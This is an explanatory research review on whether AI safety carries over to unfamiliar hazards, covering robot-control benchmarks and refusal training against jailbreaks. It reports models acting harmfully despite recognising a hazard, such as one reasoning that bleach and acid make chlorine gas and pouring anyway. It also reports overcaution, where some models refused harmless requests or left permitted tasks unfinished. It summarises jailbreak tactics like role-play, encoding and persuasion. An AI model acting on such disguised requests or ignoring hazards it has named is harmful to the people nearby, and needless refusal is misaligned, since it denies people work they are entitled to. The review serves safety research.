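A robot may push a fork into a power strip with perfect movements. A task-failure detector such as SAFE would miss the danger, because it comes from what the objects are. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call avoiding such dangers "semantic safety". Their examples include leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A robot can't easily infer these hazards from positions and shapes alone, so it needs some knowledge of the world.

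Vision-language-action (VLA) models may already contain knowledge about hazards, because developers often build them on vision-language models trained on enormous collections of text and images. But a robot may not use that knowledge when it moves.

### Skill without caution

A clumsy robot can look safe because it fails at everything, including harmful tasks. To account for this, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of simulated tasks that need similar movements but differ in meaning. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the unsafe task is to put it on a cooktop. If a robot can do the safe task but declines the unsafe one, caution is a more plausible explanation than lack of skill.

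The researchers also recorded how far each run got. A run reaches the "attempt" stage when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, and the "commit" stage when the robot or the object it is handling reaches a position just short of irreversible harm. If a robot carries out the whole dangerous movement but drops the object at the end, it has reached the commit stage without succeeding, and that failure shouldn't be counted as restraint.

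Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four vision-language-action (VLA) models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no unsafe instructions. Early in training, the models rarely completed either the safe tasks or their unsafe counterparts. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. When told to hand a dangerous object to a baby, it did so in 67% of runs, compared with 71% for the harmless equivalent. The other three models succeeded less often but showed the same pattern.

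Chen and colleagues call this "hazard amplification". Any robot that follows instructions will follow harmful ones better as its movements improve, so the rise in unsafe completions is not very surprising. The small gap at the end of training is more informative, because it suggests that the models gained almost no caution along with the skill. In one exception, all four models were much less likely to microwave an egg than to complete the matching safe task, but the results don't show whether the cause was caution or difficulty handling the egg.

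The experiment included no hazard training, so it can't show what diverse hazard training would do. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. The researchers added an equal number of automatically generated demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and then returns to a safe resting position. They also tested π0 on a physical arm, using a soft mannequin as the baby and an unplugged power strip.

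| Model | Training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks reaching "commit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, simulation | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, simulation | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| π0, physical arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% | – |
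| π0, physical arm | With refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% | – |

So robots readily learn refusals that someone demonstrates, and they still do their ordinary work almost as well. But Chen and colleagues did not report leaving one kind of hazard out of the demonstrated refusals and testing whether the robot declined it anyway. The failures that remained in simulation suggest that the robots learned narrowly. Those failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions look and sound alike, such as handing something to a baby, while the robots almost always declined more distinctive hazards such as the power outlet. A robot that had learned why the baby task was dangerous would probably have declined it as reliably as the others.

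### Naming a hazard and acting on it

To check whether the robots lacked the relevant knowledge, Chen and colleagues gave the instruction and the camera image to a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and let it block the robot's actions. This model caught an average of 77% of unsafe tasks across seven categories of hazard and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the hazards to property. In one example, it rated the risk of disposing of valuables at 0.10, the same as for two harmless tasks. This is only one example, but the coverage hypothesis predicts confident misses like it.

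Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, measured the gap between recognizing a hazard and acting on it more directly. They placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. In one test, a model had to name any hazard in the scene. In the other, the same model had to choose the robot's next action and deal with any hazard before continuing its chore. The instructions included a worked example of dealing with a hazard from a different category, so the model had been shown that hazards mattered but not how to handle the kind it faced.

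The eleven models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Gemini families, and the best of them are now more than a year old. The table shows results for the open model that was best at naming hazards and for the strongest model overall. In some tests the models received only the camera image, and in others they also received an accurate written description of the objects in view.

| Hazard | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B: named from image | Named with description | Corrected with description | Gemini 2.5 Pro: named from image | Named with description | Corrected with description |
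|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 18% | 64% | 0% | 29% | 100% | 93% |
| Falls and trips | 10% | 14% | 7% | 29% | 77% | 12% |
| Fire | 94% | 100% | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Property damage | 30% | 55% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 36% |
| Food spoilage | 6% | 32% | 8% | 50% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 79% | 100% | 15% | 86% | 93% | 29% |
| Average | 40% | 61% | 12% | 53% | 93% | 60% |

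Recognition varied enormously between hazards. A lit stove was easy, whereas a misplaced object in a crowded sink was hard to spot from an image. The written descriptions helped a lot, so many of the misses were failures of sight. (The Gemini figures rest on only 100 examples, or roughly 15 of each kind.)

Even with the description, the models corrected far fewer hazards than they named. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this gap, because only one corrective action counted as correct in each scene. But Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 81% of the time without a hazard and only 20% of the time with one, and most of the wrong choices across the models were steps towards finishing the chore. When the researchers gave Qwen the findings of a separate safety judge, its average rose to 33%. Its score rose from 1% to 71% on appliance misuse but fell from 71% to 44% on fire hazards.

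The recognition figures also overstate how well the models recognize hazards. Nearly all the models reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none. Some of those kitchens may have contained real hazards that nobody planned, and asking a model about hazards encourages it to report one. But a model that reports danger in most safe kitchens has not learned to distinguish dangerous scenes from safe ones very well. The models often failed to act on these false alarms too, and their actions matched the reported hazards less than half the time.

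### The same hazard in chat and in a control loop

Newer models do much better in conversation, though for some of them that caution doesn't carry over to controlling a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared six current models on eleven tasks in which the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from something else in the situation. In one, a lab worker asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge. The sample records show that one item is a *Salmonella* culture, and the fridge is for reagents. In another, the only free place to put a knife is a child's toy box.

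Each task comes in six forms. In one, a user asks a chatbot what an imagined robot should do. In another, the model controls a simulated robot arm, receives camera images and issues one command at a time. The other four fall between these and change one or two features, such as replacing a written scene with an image or requiring a plan written as robot commands. The information that reveals the hazard is available in all six. If the model declines, a scripted operator insists up to three times without adding information about the danger.

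Across the six models, the share of runs with a harmful action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from the three models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10%.

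In 73% of harmful runs, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. For example, when asked to combine two stock bottles, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that bleach and hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine gas, but it poured anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report. Models seemed to notice hazards less often in the control loops, where 32% of harmful runs never mentioned the hazard, compared with 3% when the model gave a single answer. Part of this difference arises because the program that classified the runs was given only the text before the harmful action for the loops, but the whole answer for the other settings.

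Many of these dangers are standard material in laboratory and household safety, so at least some were probably familiar to the models, though the setting may have been new. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations far better than control loops, and that the closed models held up because their developers also trained them on a broader range of action tasks. This would fit the coverage hypothesis, since robot control would be unfamiliar to the open models. But Alt did not test the explanation, and the closed models differ from the open ones in many other ways. A general understanding of harm that carries over to new settings, as the recognition hypothesis predicts, could equally explain why they held up. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the developers trained on.

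The two GPT models had low rates of harm, but while controlling the arm they also left 20% and 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished. In many of the harmless lab tasks, they stopped to ask where to dispose of a liquid. Asking is reasonable when a robot doesn't know the answer, but a lab might not want a robot that asks every time.

### Leaving a kind of hazard out

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed a known kind of hazard from the safety training of a risk detector for robot arms and then tested for it, which none of the experiments above did. The robot's controller is a world-action model, which chooses movements and predicts what the cameras will see. It proposes 16 commands at a time, or about a second of motion. Before the robot carries them out, the controller generates a rough image of the result for each camera.

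A small separate network called Safe-Guard then reads the current camera views, the robot's position, the proposed commands and the imagined images. It gives each command a risk score $r_k$ and the sequence as a whole another score, $r_{\text{whole}}$, and takes the highest:

$$\rho = \max\big(r_1,\dots,r_{16},\,r_{\text{whole}}\big).$$

If $\rho$ reaches a threshold, the robot backs away and plans again, so one risky command is enough to stop it. The score for the whole sequence is meant to catch hazards that don't show up in any single command, such as an object slowly slipping from the gripper.

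To get training data, the researchers altered expert demonstrations so that many of them would go wrong. For example, they lowered the target of a movement into the table, or opened the gripper slightly while it carried something. They then ran each altered movement, mostly in simulation, and labelled it by what physically happened. This produced 25,434 short examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. The hazards included three kinds of collision, five ways of dropping or unbalancing an object, a group of general movement errors, and a small group in which a sharp object approached a hand or a model animal.

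On hazards of these kinds, Safe-Guard scored far higher than ten general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements passed. Guessing scores 50%. In the basic test, the general models received the camera views, the robot's position and the commands. In the fuller test, three of them also received the imagined images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few labelled examples.

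| Test | Safe-Guard | Best general model, basic inputs | Best general model, fuller inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, mostly on familiar tasks and hazards | 96.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| 200 examples from four unseen tasks | 77.0% | 68.8% | 74.4% |

Safe-Guard's lead over the best general model shrank from 15 points to less than 3 on tasks that its training had left out, so its advantage came largely from having seen similar cases. GPT-6 Astra's broad training did help it find hazards in these unfamiliar tasks, where it caught 43 of 57 and Safe-Guard caught 36. But it also flagged 27% of the safe movements, while Safe-Guard flagged 9%.

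Shan and colleagues tested new hazards more directly. They left out one kind of deliberately constructed hazard at a time, trained on the rest, and measured recall, the share of hazards caught, on the missing kind. Recall averaged 61.3%, compared with 84.7% when Safe-Guard was trained on every kind. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over kinds and the second is a share of all hazardous examples, but it suggests that leaving out a kind of hazard raised the share missed from about 15% to 39%.

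Transfer was best from collisions with objects to collisions with the table, where recall was 78%. When every kind of hazard was in the training data, recall on the various contact hazards was between 86% and 95%. Transfer was worst from objects released too early to objects that gradually slip, where recall was 44%, compared with 71% when slips were in the training data. Both mistakes end with something falling, so a detector that had fully learned to foresee falls should have handled them similarly. The detector seems to have learned partly how each fall begins. Slips are also hard to predict, since recall was only 71% even with slips in training, and the imagined images may be too coarse to show them.

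This pattern better fits the coverage hypothesis, since recall was higher for the hazard that more closely resembled one in training. Coverage doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a detector that responded only to close copies of its training examples would have caught fewer than 44% of the slips unless it also raised many false alarms. Shan and colleagues reported no matching false-alarm rate for these recall figures. All the hazards also came from the same robots and the same method of altering demonstrations, so even the "new" ones were fairly similar to the old. Because the experiment left out one kind of hazard at a time and did not vary how many kinds remained, it can't show whether training on twenty kinds would transfer better than training on five.

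The predicted images offer some evidence that broad knowledge helps. The controller's video model drew on a large general video model and many task demonstrations to learn what robot movements lead to, without any labels for danger. Adding its predictions raised Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy on unseen tasks from 72.1% to 77.4%. On familiar tasks, the gains were largest for dropped or unbalanced objects. A detector that sees a bottle in mid-air in the predicted image depends less on having seen that particular mistake before. However, the unseen tasks were new only to the detector, because the controller had learned them from demonstrations.

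Shan and colleagues also tried a novelty detector, trained only on safe movements, that treats anything unfamiliar as risky. Unfamiliarity alone predicted danger poorly in these tests. The detector's balanced accuracy was 63.8% on new scenes from familiar tasks and 56.7% on unseen tasks, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A developer also can't read Safe-Guard's score as a probability of harm. Three training runs of the original version, which differed only in their random starting point, needed thresholds of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10. A score of 0.2 would have stopped the robot in two of them and let it continue in the third. A later version trained from scratch was more consistent, with thresholds between 0.30 and 0.45. Shan and colleagues did not report the scores of the hazards that Safe-Guard missed in the held-out test, so it is unclear whether they fell just below the threshold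 or far below it.

Even so, the detector reduced hazardous events without lowering task success. The share of trials with a hazardous event fell from 27.0% to 10.8% on four familiar simulated tasks and from 29.8% to 17.3% on four unseen ones. These results mostly concern collisions and falls, and provide little evidence about hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a knife near a hand. Only 126 of the 7,392 hazardous training examples involved a sharp object near a hand or an animal, and the researchers call that part of the work preliminary. On the test questions about a knife and a hand, seven of the ten general models also flagged at least 86% of the safe cases, apparently reacting to the knife wherever the hand was. Safe-Guard made no mistakes on these 21 questions, but its training data had included that kind of hazard.

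### Can generated dangers fill the gaps?

One response, which Felix and Yanase (2026) advocate in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, is to gather far more varied data and generate examples of dangers that nobody can safely stage. They argue that every situation a robot meets combines its own state, a task and its surroundings, so most situations are individually rare but together make up much of what it encounters. A few teams collecting data in their own labs will keep recording the same settings, whereas each independent contributor adds a new one. They would also include computer-generated variations, some of them rare and dangerous situations, from the first stage of training.

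Their central prediction is that, for a fixed number of training examples, success on unseen tasks rises with the number of contributors, environments and objects. They cite earlier research on robot manipulation in which generalization improved steadily with the variety of environments and objects. But they have not yet tested the prediction on their own robots and are developing the platform that would collect the data.

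The prediction is about completing tasks, and HazardArena shows that task performance can improve without any gain in caution. A robot with more varied experience might be better at watering plants in new homes, but also more likely to succeed if told to pour water on a power strip of a kind it hasn't seen before. Felix and Yanase's theory also treats generalization as coverage of the situations a robot will face. It explains how to make more of those situations familiar, but gives little reason to expect good judgement in the rest.

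Besides variety, Felix and Yanase rely on a detector that recognizes unfamiliar situations and stops the robot or hands control to a person. This is in some tension with their main goal of training a general-purpose robot to handle new tasks. If most situations are rare, the robot will often be somewhere unfamiliar, and a detector that stops it every time would defeat the purpose of the training. A detector that stops it only when the unfamiliar situation is dangerous must be able to recognize new dangers, which is the ability in question. The weak results of WAtcher's novelty detector illustrate the difficulty, although Felix and Yanase propose a different method that works on the robot's own internal representation.

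Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense rules a household robot would need. For instance, whether it is safe to cut a building's power depends on whether someone has scheduled maintenance. Without a complete list, nobody can generate an example for every rule. They call instead for methods that learn such rules from data, together with safeguards at every stage from data collection to deployment. They also want training data to include failures and rare or dangerous events, and they suggest that text, images and human videos from the web could replace some of the recordings that would be risky to make. So the two papers recommend similar data and disagree mainly about how much it can achieve.

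Adding a task to WAtcher's pipeline takes about an hour, and eight graphics processors produce about 1,000 labelled examples in two and a half hours. This suggests that examples are quick to generate once someone has thought of the hazard and written a rule for recognizing it. The rule was simple for a collision, which a simulator can measure as a force. A rule for serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy would be much harder to write.

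In the held-out tests, Safe-Guard caught most hazards of kinds missing from its training, so an incomplete list of hazards is still useful. But the omissions matter, and ordinary testing could easily hide their effect. Suppose one hazard in ten belongs to a kind that training left out, and recall is 61.3% on those and 84.7% on the rest. Overall recall would be about 82%, less than three points below the figure for familiar hazards, even though the robot would miss the new kinds about two and a half times as often. Real hazards of meaning may differ more from the training data than one kind of collision differs from another, which would make the true gap in recall wider.

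## Does more varied refusal training protect against new forms of harmful request?

Chatbots learn much of their caution through refusal training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a reply that declines it, and fine-tune the model to give such replies. They also include harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to decline everything. The trained model declines most plain requests of the kinds included in its training. Users can try to get around this with a jailbreak, which keeps the request but changes its form, for example by setting it in a role-play, encoding it or surrounding it with persuasive context.

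Changing the form of a harmful request may get it past a model's refusal training because the training data doesn't show which feature of a request made refusal right. If all the harmful examples are short, blunt questions about weapons or drugs, a model can fit them by refusing only questions like that, much as the classifier in Lakkaraju and colleagues' example could fit its pictures by colour alone. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses that attackers exploit. A harmful request can take a form that the safety data doesn't cover but that the model understands from pretraining. It can also include instructions that make the model's training to follow instructions compete with its training to be careful. More varied examples should help to cover more forms of request, but it is less clear that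 they resolve the competition between the two kinds of training, since a model can understand exactly what someone wants and still comply.

Tests of refusal training often use new disguises for familiar harms. These are covariate shifts and probably easier to handle than novel dangers.

### Plain and disguised examples

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) set out to add disguised requests to publicly available safety data, which contained few of them. They searched real conversations with chatbots, found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, and grouped them into about 5,700 distinct tactics. They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 requests with replies. It contains plain harmful requests; plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about bacteria in raw sushi; disguised harmful requests; and harmless requests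 written to look like jailbreaks.

To see what each kind contributed, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version added 50,000 examples of each kind. In the table, "outside jailbreaks" are human-written templates that other researchers collected.

| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Outside jailbreaks answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
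|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

A model trained without disguised examples refused almost every plain harmful request but answered more than half of the disguised ones, as one would expect if it had learned surface form. More surprisingly, a model trained only on disguised examples refused nearly all disguised harmful requests but answered 20.8% of the plain ones. If it had learned what makes a request harmful, the plain requests should have been easier to refuse.

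Removing the harmless examples made the model refuse 54.4% of disguised harmless requests, so it had apparently learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. The same change raised the failure rate on the outside jailbreaks from 14.0% to 36.7%. Harmless look-alikes may have helped because, when both harmful and harmless requests are disguised, the disguise no longer predicts the right reply and the model has to rely on the content. The reduced mixtures may also have contained fewer examples, which could explain part of the difference.

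Jiang and colleagues made their own test requests with the same method as the training data, so the 1.7% measures failures on familiar tactics. The fully trained model failed about eight times as often on the outside jailbreaks. The model without safety training had failed at similar rates on both sets, so the outside jailbreaks weren't obviously harder. Still, safety training cut failures on them from 66.0% to 14.0%, so much of the protection carried over to prompts from another source. Some of those prompts probably resembled tactics that real users had tried, and so weren't entirely new.

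### Wording, intent and tactic

Wu and colleagues also tested each of their three dimensions of diversity separately by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored five out of five for harm.

One experiment on wording compared training on 3,000 varied harmful requests with training on two less varied sets of the same size. A language model had simplified the vocabulary in one of these sets, and the other contained requests chosen because they resembled one another. On average across seven benchmarks, attacks succeeded 27% of the time against the untrained model, 19% after training on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after training on the varied one. Varied wording therefore helped, but the varied and simplified sets covered the same kinds of harm, so comparing them tested the effect of varying the wording, not the kinds of harm.

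To test the effect of varying intent, the researchers trained one model on two categories of harm and another on all 14, then attacked both with requests from every category. Both were safer overall than the untrained model. The narrowly trained model did somewhat better than the broadly trained one on its own two categories and worse on the other 12. Because the broad model had trained on those 12, the comparison shows only how leaving a category out of training affects safety in that category. It can't show whether training on 13 categories would prepare a model for a 14th better than training on two would.

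To test the effect of varying the tactic, the researchers trained three models on the same underlying requests, disguised with one class of rewording, one family of combined rewriting methods, or a mixture of six classes of attack. They then tested all three models with a role-play attack that only the mixed set had included. The attack succeeded 44% of the time against the untrained model, 49% after training on rewording alone, 36% after training on combined rewriting, and 9% after training on the mixed set. Training on rewording therefore gave no protection against the role-play attack, and training on combined rewriting gave only a little.

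Results were better on two outside collections of jailbreaks. Narrow training cut the attack success rate from 49% on one and 45% on the other to between 24% and 30%, and training on the mixture cut it to about 20%. Wu and colleagues attribute this transfer to similarities between tactics, which is also how the coverage hypothesis would explain it.

On a test that used rewording, training on the mixed set worked better (3%) than training on rewording alone (12%), although the mixed set must have included fewer reworded examples. Variety might have taught the model something more general about disguises, or the mixed examples may just have been harder. Wu and colleagues built the mixed set from disguised requests that got past the untrained model, and they describe no such filter for the two narrow sets.

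### Spreading a small budget

Variety matters most when there is little safety data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning a model on harmless data often makes it less cautious. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, which they chose either at random or evenly across categories of harm. The evenly spread sets included either any kind of safe reply or only refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts, from 0 to 4. With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

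| Safety examples added | Random | Spread over categories | Spread, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Spreading the examples across categories helped at 150 examples, though the error ranges for 1.32 and 1.48 just overlap. It had no effect at 500, probably because a large random sample already covers every category. If a category makes up 1% of the 2,483 examples the researchers drew from, a random sample of 150 misses it about one time in five, while a sample of 500 almost never does. At 150 examples, choosing only clear refusals helped about as much as spreading the examples did, so how clearly the replies refuse matters as well as which harms they cover.

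This test used new prompts but no new kinds of harm. Pham and colleagues sorted their training examples using definitions from the same work that supplied the test prompts, which fall into 14 labelled categories. The study shows how to cover a known list of harms efficiently, but it doesn't test harms outside that list.

### Languages left out of training

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, did hold out some languages from training. They separated the framing of English requests from their harmful terms so they could translate the framing and then fill in harmful, harmless or locally specific content. They trained models on the results in 44 languages and tested them in 60, using harmful requests from a different source for the tests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in the 43 trained languages other than English and in the 16 held-out languages.

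| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The held-out languages improved nearly as much as the others, so in this case the models didn't need training examples in every language. Some held-out languages had close relatives in the training data, as Bosnian did in Croatian and Serbian, but that can't fully explain the gains. Basque has no known living relatives, and its failure rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7% for Apertus and from 29.2% to 1.5% for Llama. Hausa improved least for Apertus, from 11.1% to 6.9%.

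Pretraining probably explains much of this transfer. These models had learned to connect the same content across many languages before safety training began, so a refusal learned in one language could carry over to another. A language missing from the safety data may still be familiar to the model from pretraining. The kinds of harm were also familiar. The comparison used only one set of training languages, so it also can't show whether training on 43 languages transfers better than training on five.

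Olmo's failure rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after the training, even though Amharic was in the training data. Perhaps the model had been too weak in Amharic to give a harmful answer before, and the training improved its Amharic more than its ability to refuse harmful requests. If so, its earlier low failure rate resembles the results of the robots in HazardArena, which looked safe only because they failed at everything. Despite the overall gains, some models also refused more harmless requests. Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless counterparts in languages other than English, up from 2.7%.

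### Learning reasons for refusing

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) kept the requests the same and changed the replies, whereas the studies above changed the requests. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give plain refusals to plain harmful requests, then tested it on four classes of attack that its safety training had not included. They did this with a small dataset (800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful examples) and a large one (5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful examples). The table shows how often each attack succeeded, along with results for the reasoning method they later developed.

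| Class of attack | Plain refusals, small dataset | Plain refusals, large dataset | Reasoning, small dataset | Reasoning, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Encoding | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewording | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

With plain refusals, more data of the same kind made the model worse on three of the four classes. Part of the reason may be that harmful requests made up 24% of the small dataset but only 14% of the large one. To explain the poor transfer, Wang, Qin and colleagues use a standard bound for models that face a new distribution, which they state informally as

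$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \;\leq\; \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

The error on new attacks is at most the error on training requests, plus the distance $d$ between the attacks and those requests in the model's internal features, plus an error $\lambda$ that further training cannot remove. More training examples of the same kind can reduce the training error, which was already small, but may not reduce $d$. When the researchers plotted the features, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, but disguised ones overlapped with helpful requests. Dogs and cats overlapped in the same way in Li and colleagues' image classifier.

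To test whether the model lacked the knowledge to recognize these attacks or failed to use it, the researchers sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and counted the attack as failed if any answer was safe. For the 8B model trained on the large dataset, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 92% with its single most likely answer to 32% with 64 samples. The researchers conclude that the model has enough relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently.

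That conclusion is somewhat generous, because a model that gave a safe answer at random 5% of the time would produce at least one in 64 tries about 96% of the time. But the test is a useful rough measure of confidence, which most of these studies don't record. On many of the attacks that succeeded at first, the model retained some tendency to refuse. On about a third of the persuasion attacks, none of the 64 answers was safe. The chance of a safe answer there was probably no more than a few per cent, so the model seems to have failed on those attacks with high confidence.

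The researchers try to fix this by training the model on examples of reasoning. GPT-4o, a stronger model, works through each harmful request according to written guidelines, reviews its steps, scores them for safety and bases its final reply on the score. The researchers discard examples that ignore the guidelines or fail to refuse. They then train the smaller model on the rest without showing it the guidelines, so that it learns to reason this way without them.

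This reduced failures on every class in the table without adding any new kinds of request, so the gain can't come from covering more attacks. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, not harmless requests in unusual forms, so it is less clear how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of the improvement could come from the model refusing odd-looking input in general.

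Reasoning alone was not always enough. In a smaller experiment, a model that learned to reason but not to review its reasoning failed on 30.0% of the human-written templates, barely better than the 31.5% for a model trained on plain refusals. Adding the review cut the failure rate to 11.0%, and also basing the reply on the safety score cut it to 4.5%. In one example where the reply was not based on the score, the model gave its own reasoning the lowest safety score but still answered the harmful request. The vision-language models in SafetyALFRED had a similar problem, naming hazards but continuing with their chores.

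A fifth class of attack, which was automated, succeeded on 96% of requests against the model trained on plain refusals and 68% against the model trained on reasoning. Wang, Qin and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attempts used invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about these at test time. The attack's success rate then fell to 14% against the model trained on reasoning but stayed at 96% against the other. Training on reasoning made the model much better at using advice about a new form of attack, but people had to recognize that form first.

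### Practice on trick questions

If the problem is that models respond to the surface features of a request, developers might teach them to look past such features in general, using questions unrelated to safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Routine Compliance* with what they call cunning questions, such as whether a wallet that got lighter after shopping means that its owner is healthier. They compare the mistake behind many jailbreaks to that of a model that recommends walking to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

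They took 72,000 such questions from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum, and sorted the traps into eleven types, such as ambiguity, wordplay and reversed causality. During training, the model writes its own answer to each question. A frozen copy of the same model, which also receives a hint explaining the trap, then computes its own probabilities for each next word in that answer. The model being trained learns to match those probabilities without receiving the hint.

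Some of the models then went through ordinary safety training on about 5,000 examples, half of them plain harmful requests with refusals and half sensitive but harmless questions. This data contained no jailbreaks, so it didn't cover the disguises used in the tests, though it did cover most of the kinds of harm, such as fraud, drugs and weapons. The table's first three result columns give the share of answers or conversations that a guard model judged unsafe or controversial. The last column gives refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

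| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | Strata-Sword (plain and disguised requests) | SafeDialBench (long conversations) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | None added | 83% | 59.4% | 56% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | Trick questions | 72% | 50.0% | 55% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | Safety | 83% | 37.8% | 52% | 7.6% |
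| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | Trick questions, then safety | 73% | 25.2% | 46% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 82% | 38.4% | 63% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trick questions | 64% | 39.6% | 58% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Safety | 74% | 30.0% | 56% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trick questions, then safety | 53% | 19.8% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 77% | 34.3% | 65% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trick questions | 47% | 30.5% | 59% | 2.0% |
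| Qwen3-8B | Safety | 65% | 23.3% | 59% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trick questions, then safety | 41% | 14.2% | 50% | 8.0% |

The DeepSeek model failed 83% of the time on WildJailbreak with or without ordinary safety training. Practising on trick questions before safety training lowered this to 73%. For the two Qwen models, the failure rate fell from 74% to 53% and from 65% to 41%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly, by two prompts out of 250 for DeepSeek and by two percentage points for each Qwen model. Across all nine comparisons with ordinary safety training, failures fell by an average of 12 points.

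This is the refusal-training result most favourable to the recognition hypothesis, because training on one kind of misleading prompt helped with a very different kind. On WildJailbreak, training on trick questions alone worked better than safety training alone for all three models, but the lowest failure rate was still 41%. In another study, Llama 2 failed on 1.7% of similar requests after training on WildJailbreak. The two studies used different judges, but a gap that large suggests that training directly on this kind of request protects much better.

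The benefit shrank when Wang, Xu and colleagues added trick questions to SInternal, a stronger safety method that also trains models to judge the safety of their own answers. The average failure rate fell from 17.4% to 15.1%, but it rose in two of the nine comparisons. SInternal trains on prompts from WildJailbreak, so that benchmark is no longer a new test. Excluding WildJailbreak, the average fell from about 18.9% to 16.9%.

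The main result has several other possible explanations. About 1% of the questions (681) concerned safety, and the researchers did not retrain the models without them. The hints may also have conveyed some caution about sensitive topics. The researchers ran each kind of training only once per model, so small differences could be chance. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method. Training the models on 72,000 ordinary questions by the same method would show whether the traps mattered or whether extra practice at reasoning was enough.

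### What the theory promises

The paper's first proposition describes when practice on trick questions should carry over to disguised requests. It splits a request into its meaning $z$ and its surface $n$, and assumes that the model's internal representation is approximately

$$h(z,n) = Wz + Vn.$$

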